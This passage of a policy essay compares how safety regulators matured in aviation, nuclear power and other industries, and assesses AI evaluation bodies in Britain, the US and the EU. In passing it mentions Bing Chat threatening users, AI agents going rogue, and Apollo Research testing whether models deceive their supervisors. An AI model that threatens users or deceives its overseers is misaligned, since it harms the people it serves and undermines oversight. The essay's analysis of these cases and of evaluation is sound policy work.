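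In 2002, for example, a piece of insulating foam broke off during the launch of the space shuttle *Atlantis* and damaged a booster rocket. The mission succeeded, and NASA did little to investigate. A few months later the same fault, foam breaking off at launch, destroyed *Columbia* and killed its crew of seven. Only then did investigators go through 30,000 documents, hold more than 200 interviews and recommend 29 changes.

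In *Study shows failure better teacher than success* (2010), a press release from his university, Desai advises organisations to study small failures and near misses instead of waiting for large ones. Aviation does this routinely through its reporting systems, so an industry doesn't always need a disaster to learn.

In *Learning from Complexity*, Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) compared 310 American airlines that had a total of 1,346 accidents and less serious incidents from 1983 to 1997. Two readers sorted the causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error or poor maintenance. Haunschild and Sullivan then measured how varied each airline's causes had been over the previous three years and checked whether its rate of accidents and incidents fell afterwards.

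Airlines whose accidents and incidents had more varied causes improved more. The average rate was 4.07 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures. A one-standard-deviation increase in the variety of causes across an airline's events was associated with 1.66 fewer per 100,000 departures. The corresponding decrease was 0.88 for variety within single events and, by the study's figures, only about 0.2 for the number of past events.

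One airline executive described how different kinds of accidents can help reveal a shared cause. A pilot at his company had an accident after taking off without removing ice from the plane. Within a year, a maintenance crew in a hurry forgot to replace some engine covers, and both engines lost oil in flight. The two accidents seemed unrelated until the airline noticed that its emphasis on leaving on time had contributed to both. If both had been icing accidents, managers might simply have blamed the pilots.

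The largest airlines did not follow this pattern. They improved as the whole industry gained experience, whatever the causes of their own accidents. Airlines with more severe past events tended to have higher rates afterwards, which does not fit the idea that airlines learn most from the worst disasters.

The airline figures are also a direct test of a common pace, because all the airlines had the same regulator. In the 1983–1997 data, the largest airlines had 1.18 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, and the smallest had 8.78. Haunschild and Sullivan reproduce older accident rates from the economist Nancy Rose, a few of which are below.

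| Airline | Accidents per million departures, 1957–1960 | 1981–1986 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | 95.5 | 3.3 | 29 times |
| TWA | 19.4 | 1.6 | 12 times |
| United | 11.5 | 4.5 | 2.6 times |
| Continental | 13.2 | 7.8 | 1.7 times |

Alaska was a small airline in the 1950s, so a few accidents could have raised its rate a lot. Even so, four companies under the same rules improved at very different speeds over the same three decades. It would therefore be surprising if whole industries shared a pace.

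### A statistical problem with these studies

*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* argues that a common way of measuring this kind of learning can show learning where there is none. The method uses the numbers of an organisation's past successes and failures to predict whether its next attempt will fail.

If failures occur purely at random across 1,000 launches, the count of past failures stays the same between one failure and the next, while the count of successes rises. Each failure therefore occurs when the count of successes is at its highest since the previous failure. Because of this pattern, the method indicates that successes make failure more likely and that past failures make it less likely. When applied to simulated random data, it gave the correct result, no effect, less than 1 per cent of the time.

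The paper then analyzed 111,719 American liver transplants. The common method appeared to show that hospitals learned from patients' deaths, but it showed an effect about twice as strong in random data. A better method, which used only recent operations, produced no direct evidence of learning. When a patient died within a day of a transplant, the next patient at the same hospital was, if anything, more likely to die.

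The paper lists the rocket and airline studies among those with similar designs, though it doesn't claim to refute either. The problem looks more serious for Madsen and Desai's rocket study, because it counted successes and failures over an organisation's whole history, and its main result resembles what the method finds in random data. Haunschild and Sullivan's airline study covered only the previous three years, and its main result concerns the variety of causes. But airlines with more events also tended to have more varied ones, so this study isn't free of the problem either.

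Desai and Madsen (2022) later studied the time between attempts in *Take Your Time?*, using all orbital launches from 1957 to 2017. Launching again quickly generally helped organisations learn, but a slower pace was better after a recent failure or when the work was new or complex. If that is right, neither years nor accumulated use is a good measure of pace on its own.

### How accurate are forecasts by analogy?

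In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky recommended forecasting from past cases to correct overconfident predictions. Kahneman later called this the "outside view", in which a forecaster looks at how similar projects turned out. Forecasting from the details of the project at hand is the "inside view".

Kahneman illustrated the outside view with a mistake of his own. He was on a team in Israel that was writing a school textbook on judgement and decision-making and expected to finish in about two years. He asked a colleague, an expert on curriculums, how long other teams had taken. The colleague, whose own guess a moment earlier had been as optimistic as everyone else's, recalled that about 40 per cent had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The book took eight years. The teams that never finished correspond to industries without a regulator, and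 leaving them out would have made even the outside view too optimistic.

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who studies large projects, turned the idea into a routine procedure called reference-class forecasting. In a 2002 study, he and his colleagues compared the planned and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Nine in ten cost more than planned, and rail projects went over by an average of 45 per cent. In 2004, British transport officials began adding a standard percentage to cost estimates, based on what similar projects had cost. For a new railway, they would add 40 per cent for an even chance of staying within budget, or 57 per cent for a four-in-five chance.

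That record is strong evidence that planners' unaided estimates are too low, but much weaker support for a forecast about regulators. Flyvbjerg had 258 projects with similar contracts and a clear monetary outcome, while the table of industries has seven rows and much vaguer milestones.

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested experts on a harder kind of problem, predicting the decisions people would make in eight conflicts. Experts who used their unaided judgement were right 32 per cent of the time, little better than chance. Other experts listed similar past conflicts, rated how similar each was and matched its outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the new conflict. An administrator then used their answers to produce forecasts, 46 per cent of which were right. The figure rose to 60 per cent for experts who could think of at least two analogies and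 had direct experience of the closest one.

The 60 per cent may partly reflect these experts' experience, which might have helped them predict better by any method. Confidence is a poor substitute for experience. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* describes a related study of unaided experts in which 28 per cent of high-confidence forecasts were right, compared with 41 per cent of low-confidence ones. There were only 103 forecasts, so the gap could be chance, but there was no sign that confidence helped.

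Analogies also improved forecasts in later tests. *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2014) found that they raised accuracy by an average of 8.4 per cent over unaided judgement. In *Relative performance of judgmental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects* (2022), 55 people with some expertise did better with a looser version of the method. They did better still when they pooled their analogies in groups, whereas Green and Armstrong had found that working together made no difference.

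This evidence suggests that careful comparison with past cases works better than a hunch. But nobody in these tests had to predict how many years an institution would take to mature. Choosing among a few possible outcomes of a conflict is easier than choosing a date in the next century.

### Whether AI has a reference class

Narayanan and Kapoor object to numerical forecasts about AI in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. A forecast based on past cases is less reliable the more the causes of the new case differ from those of the past ones. They suggest that using a different set of past drivers might change a car insurer's risk estimate by 20 per cent, which the insurer can tolerate. They find no past event similar enough to human extinction caused by AI to be useful in forecasting it.

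They concede that this is a matter of degree, and they are writing about extinction rather than regulators. The objection is weaker for regulators, because governments have set them up many times and the people involved had much the same motives each time, whereas nobody has seen AI cause an extinction. It still matters somewhat, because adding a few forgotten industries can raise the median wait from 39 years to 83, a far bigger change than the insurer's 20 per cent.

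The usual reply is that a loose reference class is better than none. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, on the possibility that Greece would leave the euro. No country had ever left the euro, but a forecaster could still look at failed negotiations, countries that had withdrawn from international agreements, or forced changes of currency. Each class gives a different estimate, and the forecaster can use the spread between them to judge how uncertain the forecast is.

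A loose reference class can also restrain an extreme guess. Six of the seven industries have been observed for more than ten years, and none of those six got a separate regulator within ten years of first commercial use. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule of thumb for small samples, adds one success and one failure to that record, which gives the next industry about a one in eight chance of getting a regulator in that time. Someone who puts the chance at 80 per cent may be right, but should be able to name what is different this time. The record also doesn't support certainty that a regulator will take 40 years.

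## Whether AI shares the conditions that set the pace

The third premise of the forecasting argument is that whatever set the pace in older industries is also present in AI. Those industries had no common pace, but the premise still matters, because AI could be consistently faster or slower than they were. Six conditions seem to have helped their safety institutions mature:

1. People could see accidents, trace their causes and survive to fix them.
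2. The product stayed the same long enough for someone to test it.
3. People could define a failure and measure it.
4. Customers, insurers or the firms themselves gained from oversight they could trust.
5. Governments could find the activity and control it.
6. New bodies could copy methods from older ones.

The list comes from a handful of cases, and nobody has measured how many years each condition saved.

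### Accidents that people can see and survive

A boiler explosion killed people at a known time and place and left wreckage to examine. Most of the public was unharmed and could demand a law. In aviation, flight recorders and compulsory inquiries later helped investigators explain even crashes that killed everyone on board.

Many AI harms are harder to see. A job applicant rejected by a biased system may never learn that software made the decision. If a criminal uses a chatbot to plan a crime, the police may not be able to tell how much it helped. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) similarly argues that AI attacks between states are more ambiguous than a nuclear strike and harder to attribute.

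The developer also holds most of the evidence. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, an assistant that occasionally threatened its users. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them. The paper also quotes legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the document in court. Aviation had a similar problem until pilots got protection for reporting their own mistakes.

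The most serious difference is that an AI accident could, some researchers fear, be so large that nobody could recover from it, and the industry could not learn from it. A clean record beforehand would offer little reassurance. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986.

But accidents in older industries were often hard to see too. Radiation is invisible, and the British public waited about thirty years to read the full report on the Windscale fire. AI is easier to investigate in one respect, because a company can record every instruction a model receives and every action it takes, and can then run the same model again, which is impossible with a crashed plane. Outside investigators mainly lack the right to see those records. A law could give them that right, but no law would help after an accident that caused human extinction.

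A visible disaster doesn't guarantee a quick response either. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich argues that it is too simple to say the shock of Hiroshima convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Governments set up the first international nuclear authority, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in 1957, twelve years after the bombing.

### Products that change during the test

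The FAA can spend years certifying an airliner because airlines will fly the same design for decades. AI developers may change a model, or the software around it, within weeks. The American scheme for grading secure computers struggled even with products that changed every few years.

Even a model that never changes is hard to test fully. Wallsten calls AI "omni-use" because one model can be a medical research tool or a weapons design assistant, depending on what the user types. An engineer testing a wing knows roughly what loads it will meet, but someone testing a model can't list everything people will ask it to do or all the other software they will connect it to.

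Regulators can deal with some of this by overseeing how a company makes changes. Similarly, British offshore operators must revise the safety case when they connect a new well. Casper and colleagues separate "substantive" rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from "process" rules, which limit how they do it. A process rule, such as a duty to register each large model, assess its risks and document how to shut it down, still applies when the next model arrives.

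Process rules are a weaker safeguard, though, because compliance can show that a company looked for dangers but not that it found them. The Nimrod aircraft's safety case was largely a paperwork exercise of this kind. An AI regulator would still need staff who could test the current model and judge whether the company's own assessment was sound.

### Agreeing on what counts as failure

An exploded boiler is a failure by anyone's definition, and so is a melted reactor core. Wallsten finds at least four meanings of "AI safety" in use:

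- making systems pursue the goals their designers intended
- testing models for dangerous abilities
- making products reliable
- designing institutions to govern the most advanced AI

A company could do well by one of these definitions and badly by another.

Tests can also measure the wrong thing. Casper and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ren and others, which found that many tests of harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general ability. A score may therefore rise because the model has become more capable rather than safer. Casper and colleagues add that developers can fairly easily train a model not to make openly harmful statements about a group, but models with this training still show subtler biases in the words and ideas they connect with different groups.

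Röhrlich argues that people had to negotiate the line between peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology, even though that line seems to have been much clearer than the equivalent lines for AI. Most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where peaceful use ended. Standards for drugs also had to be developed, and until 1962 American law had no general requirement to show that a medicine worked.

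Working out such definitions takes time. According to Wallsten, the RAND Corporation and other researchers spent roughly fifteen years, starting in the late 1940s, developing the basic concepts of nuclear strategy, such as second-strike capability (a country's ability to hit back after a surprise attack). He proposes a similar institute for AI, with about 14 scholars and a budget of $12 million a year, to work for a decade or more. He concedes that the nuclear concepts might have emerged without RAND, so fifteen years is only a loose guide to how long similar work on AI would take.

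Regulators can act without a complete theory of AI safety. They could start with narrow failures that most people would recognise, such as a model giving working instructions for making a nerve agent or breaking into a computer its user never asked it to touch. The steamboat Act of 1852 set numerical limits on boiler pressure 63 years before American engineers published a single boiler code.

### Who gains from trusted oversight

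American airlines asked for federal rules partly because the public was sceptical of flying. Fire insurers paid for early electrical testing because they lost money when buildings burned down. AI companies have found plenty of customers without any equivalent of an aircraft certificate, so they have less reason to ask for one.

Kolt (2024) argues that leading AI developers face significant pressure to outpace their competitors and are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm their systems cause. One such developer, Anthropic, pioneered voluntary safety commitments and had promised not to train models above certain levels of capability without proven safeguards. Wallsten reports that in February 2026 the company dropped this absolute promise, citing competition as a reason. Under the new policy, it would delay development only if it led the field and judged the risk of catastrophe to be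 significant.

Delay may weaken governments further. Steven Callander, whose work Wallsten summarises, describes a race in which officials learn about a new industry while the industry gains the political power to shape its own rules. If he is right, a regulator that waits can end up better informed but less able to act. Private spaceflight fits this, since the companies support the ban on passenger safety rules and Congress keeps extending it.

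Optimists reply that competition rewards companies for being safe. *Radical Optionality*, which favours building up government capacity early, accepts that this is partly true. A hospital or bank that may have to pay for a model's mistakes has good reason to want independent tests. The incentive is much weaker when the harm falls on strangers, such as the victims of a cyber-attack.

AI companies may also come to fear each other's accidents, as nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island. But those operators already had a regulator that could shut them down.

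Governments can create the incentive where the market doesn't. Hatz reports a proposal to adapt nuclear liability law to AI catastrophes. Nuclear law often makes the operator responsible for the damage and requires insurance. A safety rule that binds every developer would also let a company be careful without falling behind less careful competitors, at least within the same country.

### Finding and controlling the activity

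A reactor or an oil platform is large, expensive and easy for an inspector to find. In a RAND study, Vermeer compared four earlier technologies on this and three other features. Some of his entries describe a technology's early years. The internet, for example, posed no obvious threat to human safety at that stage. The table below adds a final column for frontier AI, which is a judgement based mainly on Wallsten's account.

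| Feature | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious safety or security risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| High barriers to entry | Yes | Falling | No | No | High for training, low for running a copy |
| Physical things to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Chips, but not copies of models |

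Encryption is the most discouraging case for controlling AI software. Until the 1970s it was almost entirely a government activity. Academics then invented public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA) tried to stop the funding of such research, and then to use arms-export rules against it. In 1979 the NSA began talking to academics instead, and they agreed on a limited system of security review.

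That agreement didn't last. For about two decades, American companies needed an exemption or the government's approval to export strong encryption, even as banks and online shops came to depend on it. In 1996 a National Academies report concluded that the benefits of wider use outweighed the disadvantages, and the government removed most of the export controls within a few years. The controls probably slowed the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but determined users got it anyway. The controls also left weak encryption in common standards, which Vermeer links to flaws that researchers found as late as 2023 in a radio standard used by emergency services.

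Whether AI resembles encryption depends on which activity a government wants to control. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. Officials could track the chips, have cloud companies report large customers, or look for unusual electricity use. Mauricio Baker, one of the researchers in Hatz's review, studied how countries verify nuclear arms treaties. He thinks the difficulties of verification could be manageable for AI too if governments prepare early and focus on hardware.

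Control is much harder once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with suitable computers can then run a copy for a tiny fraction of the cost of training the model, and nobody can recall the copies. Governments can find the companies that build frontier models, which is enough to set up a regulator, but they can't find everyone who uses a copy.

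### Borrowed methods

INPO, the nuclear operators' institute, opened just nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, partly because it could hire people the Navy had trained. AI overseers also have plenty to borrow from other industries. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023), a British policy briefing, matches kinds of AI harm with methods used elsewhere. The rule that drug makers must provide evidence before they sell a product is a possible model for AI that might fail by accident, and the rule that banks must check their customers' identities is a possible model for preventing misuse. The briefing doesn't assess how well these methods work in their own industries.

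Some borrowed methods will need changes. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) explains that American regulators had applied existing rules to AI in hiring, credit and housing for years before ChatGPT. But policymakers designed their tools for predictive systems, such as those that score loan applicants, and will need new tools to enforce the law on systems that generate text and images.

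A new institution can copy methods more easily than it can build up a trained staff. The Ada Lovelace Institute lists seven British regulators, including those for aviation, medicines and nuclear power. In 2022 they had annual budgets of roughly £36 million to £154 million and between 336 and 2,945 employees each. In 2023 the British government committed £100 million over 18 months to its new AI taskforce, or about £67 million a year. That was within the range of the older regulators' budgets, but it was a one-off payment, while they had regular funding.

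New overseers may also be able to use AI to work faster. A model could read a company's safety documents, write test questions and search records for warning signs. This would have helped the slow computer-security evaluators of the 1980s, but it would do much less to speed up a legislature or a court. Developers can also use the same tools to change their products faster. An evaluator who relies on a model must be able to tell when it is wrong, especially if the company being inspected built it.

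### What the nuclear analogy is good for

Hatz's review of 43 works describes the purposes for which scholars compare AI with nuclear history. She searched academic databases and the web for nuclear terms combined with "artificial intelligence", and checked the reference lists of the works she selected. She kept English-language works that focused mainly on AI risk or governance and explicitly drew on the nuclear case, but excluded those that made no recommendations for AI or barely engaged with nuclear history. The remaining works covered the early control of a new technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety regulation.

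These rules suit a review of lessons, but they make the review a poor guide to how many scholars find the comparison useful. Scholars who think there is little to learn from nuclear history are unlikely to write papers drawing lessons from it.

The works repeatedly mention the same differences:

- AI is software, while nuclear technology depends on physical materials.
- AI is advancing much faster.
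- Private companies lead AI development, while governments controlled nuclear technology from the start.
- Outsiders have more trouble monitoring AI and verifying promises about it.
- People don't agree about AI's dangers as they did about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology is still useful in three ways. First, it provides concepts for thinking about rivalry. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states hold back from seeking dominance because rivals could attack their AI infrastructure. Second, it helps identify mistakes to avoid. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as an attempt to secure American superiority. Third, it makes bold proposals easier to discuss,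 because governments once seriously considered giving up national control of nuclear technology.

Forecasting a date is not one of these purposes. It is closer to copying a nuclear policy directly, which Hatz accepts would require close similarity. A warning about the Baruch Plan, by contrast, is useful to AI negotiators however long their talks last.

Two limits she reports also weaken a forecast more than they weaken a warning. Nobody can rerun history to see what else might have happened, and the nuclear age is a single case. She adds that AI is developing so fast that the most relevant analogy may change faster than researchers can study it.

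Comparison can still help a forecaster by suggesting what to watch. Regulators in both aviation and nuclear power kept a duty to promote the industry long after they gained the power to regulate it, so a forecaster should check whether a new AI agency has both jobs.

### How much of the old model to keep

The Ada Lovelace Institute wants governments to regulate AI with methods already used in other industries. It argues that governments already have ways to manage uncertain technologies, and that people who say regulation must wait because AI is new and complex are ignoring them. It found that all the regimes it compared were based on statute and that none relied on self-regulation alone.

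The works on domestic regulation in Hatz's review are similarly optimistic. Several recommend a single outside body with a clear mandate, and some propose that developers decide in advance which events they will report. They also adapt the old models, in one case by having private auditors check a company's security and management while a public body takes part directly in the most safety-critical tests.

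Wallsten thinks the old templates fit AI much less well. AI advances faster than officials can describe it, has almost unlimited uses and is cheap to copy, so he expects both exhaustive testing and restricted access to fail. He admits that biotechnology, finance and cyber-attacks each have some of these features, but he considers the combination new. He wants research before rules because a bad rule in a fast-moving field can draw money and talent in the wrong direction. The worry is reasonable, but a research programme lasting a decade or more would also give the industry time to gain the political power that Callander describes.

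Narayanan and Kapoor agree that AI methods improve quickly but expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology* separates inventing a method, building an application and getting people to adopt it. Prospect describes two of their examples. Hospital systems for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, have often failed in real use. Self-driving cars have taken far longer than people expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road.

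If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, institutions will have time to deal with problems as they appear. According to the legal review site Jotwell, they think new safety laws against catastrophic harm from human-level AI would be premature and probably aimed at the wrong targets. People who see AI as a normal technology prefer to strengthen existing rules and give existing institutions more capacity.

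*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that adoption is slow in safety-critical fields but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate AI's impact. Their timetable is also less reassuring for harms that don't depend on wide adoption. A criminal can misuse a model on the day it comes out, even though a hospital may take ten years to trust it. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on resilience to limit such harms, but they admit that governments have been slow to fund it.

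*Radical Optionality* also expects institutions to move slowly, but it reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that governments can't wait for the most powerful systems to arrive, because building the capacity to govern AI takes years. The argument assumes a real possibility that within ten years AI will be as transformative as the industrial revolution. Someone who finds that very unlikely has much less reason to hurry.

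In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor warn against "extraordinary" government intervention. Downes, who disagrees with the essay, quotes three features of such intervention. It tends to restrict activity because of anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, limits the liberty of people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal processes of government.

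However, acting on anticipated harm is normal in some industries, including the drug industry. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that Congress required proof of a drug's safety only after the sulfanilamide deaths.

### Waiting for proof of harm

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required companies to take safety measures before training certain powerful models. He said the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". That year Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers made a more careful version of the argument. They wrote that a risk should meet a high standard of evidence before governments make major policy commitments.

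Casper and colleagues object that governments may never get the evidence if they wait for it. Companies know a great deal about the risks and can choose what to publish. Researchers tend to study harms that are easy to measure, and many academic computer scientists have received money from large technology companies. A lack of proof may therefore mean only that nobody with access has looked properly.

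Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, such as a ban on using a model in a certain way. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these rules produce the missing information. They propose 15 process rules, including independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 by February 2025. Britain and the United States had each fully adopted one, by setting up a government institute to study AI.

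Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation, and Casper and colleagues rely heavily on this history. Such examples are easy to choose in hindsight. In genetic engineering, by contrast, scientists acted early and turned out to have overestimated the danger of routine work. Casper and colleagues also criticise five of Bommasani's group for not disclosing their ties to companies. This is a good reason to check the group's argument closely, but it doesn't make it wrong.

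The case for early rules is strongest when the rules are cheap. Casper and colleagues think the risk that registering models will create unnecessary paperwork is practically negligible, which seems fair. Independent assessments can cost far more, as manufacturers found when they applied for computer-security certificates.

Information also does little good if nobody acts on it. The Ada Lovelace Institute says that governments treated climate change as a research question for decades instead of regulating. An AI law that only collected reports could have the same result.

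### Speed and form

Visible accidents and companies' interests mainly affect how soon a regulator gains legal power. In the older industries, most separate regulators were created after a disaster, while American aviation got its first safety law at the industry's request. Both conditions are weaker in AI, which would tend to delay binding oversight. The delay isn't inevitable, since the European Union passed its AI law without waiting for a disaster. Mandatory incident reporting would make accidents easier to see, and liability law could give companies a stronger interest in preventing them.

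Overseers become competent sooner when the product is stable and people agree on what counts as failure. AI mostly lacks both conditions, so its testers will probably need longer to earn outsiders' trust than the testers of electrical goods did. Computer security is more like AI, and the broad evaluation of operating systems had not earned that trust after three decades. Borrowed methods and AI tools could speed this up by helping new testing bodies get started, but they don't make those bodies independent.

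Control over the activity mostly affects the form of oversight. If the danger comes mainly from a few companies with enormous numbers of chips, governments can license those companies much as they license reactor operators. If it comes mainly from copies that anyone can run, governments will have to rely more on defences such as secure software and checks on people who order dangerous materials. The range of AI's uses also affects only the form, because it helps determine whether a country creates one AI regulator or has its medical, financial and aviation regulators oversee AI in their own fields.

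## AI evaluation bodies: mandate, access, money and legal force

The British and American governments both have teams that test frontier AI before its release, but neither team can make a company hand over a model. The European Union's AI Office can require this, but it has only been able to punish a refusal since August 2026.

The table below scores the main bodies for authority and independence on the same 0 to 3 scale used for the steamboat laws. An authority score of 0 here means the body itself has no legal power over AI developers.

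| Body | Began | Money | How it gets to see a model | Authority | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | November 2023 | About $80 million a year, plus £120 million in the October 2026 Budget | The company agrees | 0 | 1 |
| US centre (CAISSI) | November 2023 | $10 million a year | The company agrees | 0 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | Early 2024 | Part of the European Commission's budget | It can demand access | 2–3 | 1–2 |
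| METR and Apollo Research | 2022 and 2023 | Mostly private funding | The company agrees | 0 | 1 |

### Britain: more money, no new powers

The AI Security Institute is a directorate of Britain's science and technology department. It grew out of the taskforce the government funded in 2023 and had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with recruiting top technical people into government for less than companies pay. They also count similar organisations in 10 other countries, many of which had British help.

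AISI relies on the goodwill of the companies whose models it tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that this arrangement, which centers on pre-release access to the most advanced models, has been under threat. Although taxpayers fund AISI, it scores only 1 for independence because the companies control its access.

AISI has no statute, so ministers can change its mandate without Parliament's approval. In February 2025 they replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security" and told it to concentrate on crime and national security.

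AISI's budget has grown quickly. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the American centre's $10 million a year at about one-eighth of AISI's budget, which implies roughly $80 million a year. That is within the range of budgets of the seven older British regulators that the Ada Lovelace Institute compared. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

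Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the same Budget set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. The unit would be Britain's closest equivalent to an accident investigator for AI. It will need a legal right to see developers' records to explain much about these incidents.

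Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats* reports that government officials will also examine how to identify and report near misses. Narayan, the AI minister, promised in the same October speech to "legislate wherever necessary" to protect the country from AI-enabled attacks.

On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He called for independent experts to check how developers manage the risks. He asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), but did not announce a law to compel them. AISI is to publish proposals for international standards, and Burnham wants the G20 to sign an agreement in November 2027.

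A reasonable argument for leaving AISI without powers is that companies might be more guarded about sharing unfinished models if it could fine them. American aviation solved a similar problem by sending pilots' confidential reports to NASA instead of the FAA. But that arrangement worked alongside a regulator with full powers, which Britain lacks for frontier AI. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder.

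### The United States: three names in three years

The Biden administration announced the American centre in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that, for now, the order defines the new term to cover the same technologies as the old one.

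The centre's other troubles matter more than its name. An Associated Press investigation, which appeared as Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), found the following:

- The Commerce Department hired a director in April 2026, and he lost the job within days.
- His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.
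- The centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.
- Officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office.

The last point rests on two unnamed former officials, but a separate report supports it. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an account by the news website The Information of a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, whom the commerce secretary had invited about six months earlier to help manage the centre.

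Supporters think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. It needs the money, since its $10 million budget is about a fifth of the smallest among those seven British regulators. Even OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money. But critics fear officials might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry, which the administration wants to lead the world.

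The scale measures only whether operators control the people who judge them, so it doesn't capture political interference. CAISSI scores 1 because companies decide what it may test, and it would still score 1 even if politicians had no power over it. Politicians also interfered with the steamboat inspectors of the 1850s, replacing some of the best of them.

On 3 August 2026 the White House announced that it had finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reports that the White House had not released the document, the measures testers would use or the date companies would start. The public can't yet find out what a frontier model has to do to pass an American government test, although anyone can look up how a car did in a government crash test.

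### The European Union: powers that began in August 2026

The European Commission set up its AI Office in early 2024, and by 2025 it had more than 125 staff. The office enforces the part of the EU's AI Act that covers general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or send in outside experts, and require access through the developer's software or source code. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model.

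Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on sale before the duties began.

These powers would normally earn a 3 for authority, because one office can punish any developer under a stated standard. The lower end of the range reflects a gap in the law. The duties mostly apply to models placed on the European market, so they may not cover a dangerous model used only for its developer's own research. Developers also don't need approval before they release a model, whereas an aircraft maker needs the FAA's approval before it sells a plane.

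Independence is harder to score. Developers don't choose the AI Office or pay for it, and it can demand the evidence it wants, which is enough for a 2. But it must also encourage AI development and use in Europe. The Atomic Energy Commission scored 1 largely because it promoted the industry it regulated, and a strict scorer would give the AI Office a 1 for the same reason. The office can't yet score a 3, because four months of enforcement is too short a record to show whether its staff can rule against a powerful company and keep their jobs.

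### The international network and private evaluators

Governments launched an International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, with ten members including Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan and Kenya. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They share testing methods and run joint exercises, but the network has no power over companies or its own members. It has even less legal force than the nuclear safety convention, which requires countries to report on themselves.

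METR, a non-profit organisation in California, measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own. It began in 2022 as a team within another research organisation and became independent in 2023. Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023, specialises in testing whether models deceive the people who use or supervise them. Both depend on developers for early access to models. The AP investigation found that companies can limit outside evaluators' access or stop using them.

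AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, works on the rules for auditing but doesn't audit companies itself, so the scale doesn't apply to it. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026 with $7.5 million in donations.

### Four levels of assurance

AVERI launched with a detailed proposal by Brundage and colleagues. They defined "frontier AI auditing" as an outside check of a developer's safety claims and practices that relies on confidential information, and concluded that no such auditing yet existed in December 2025.

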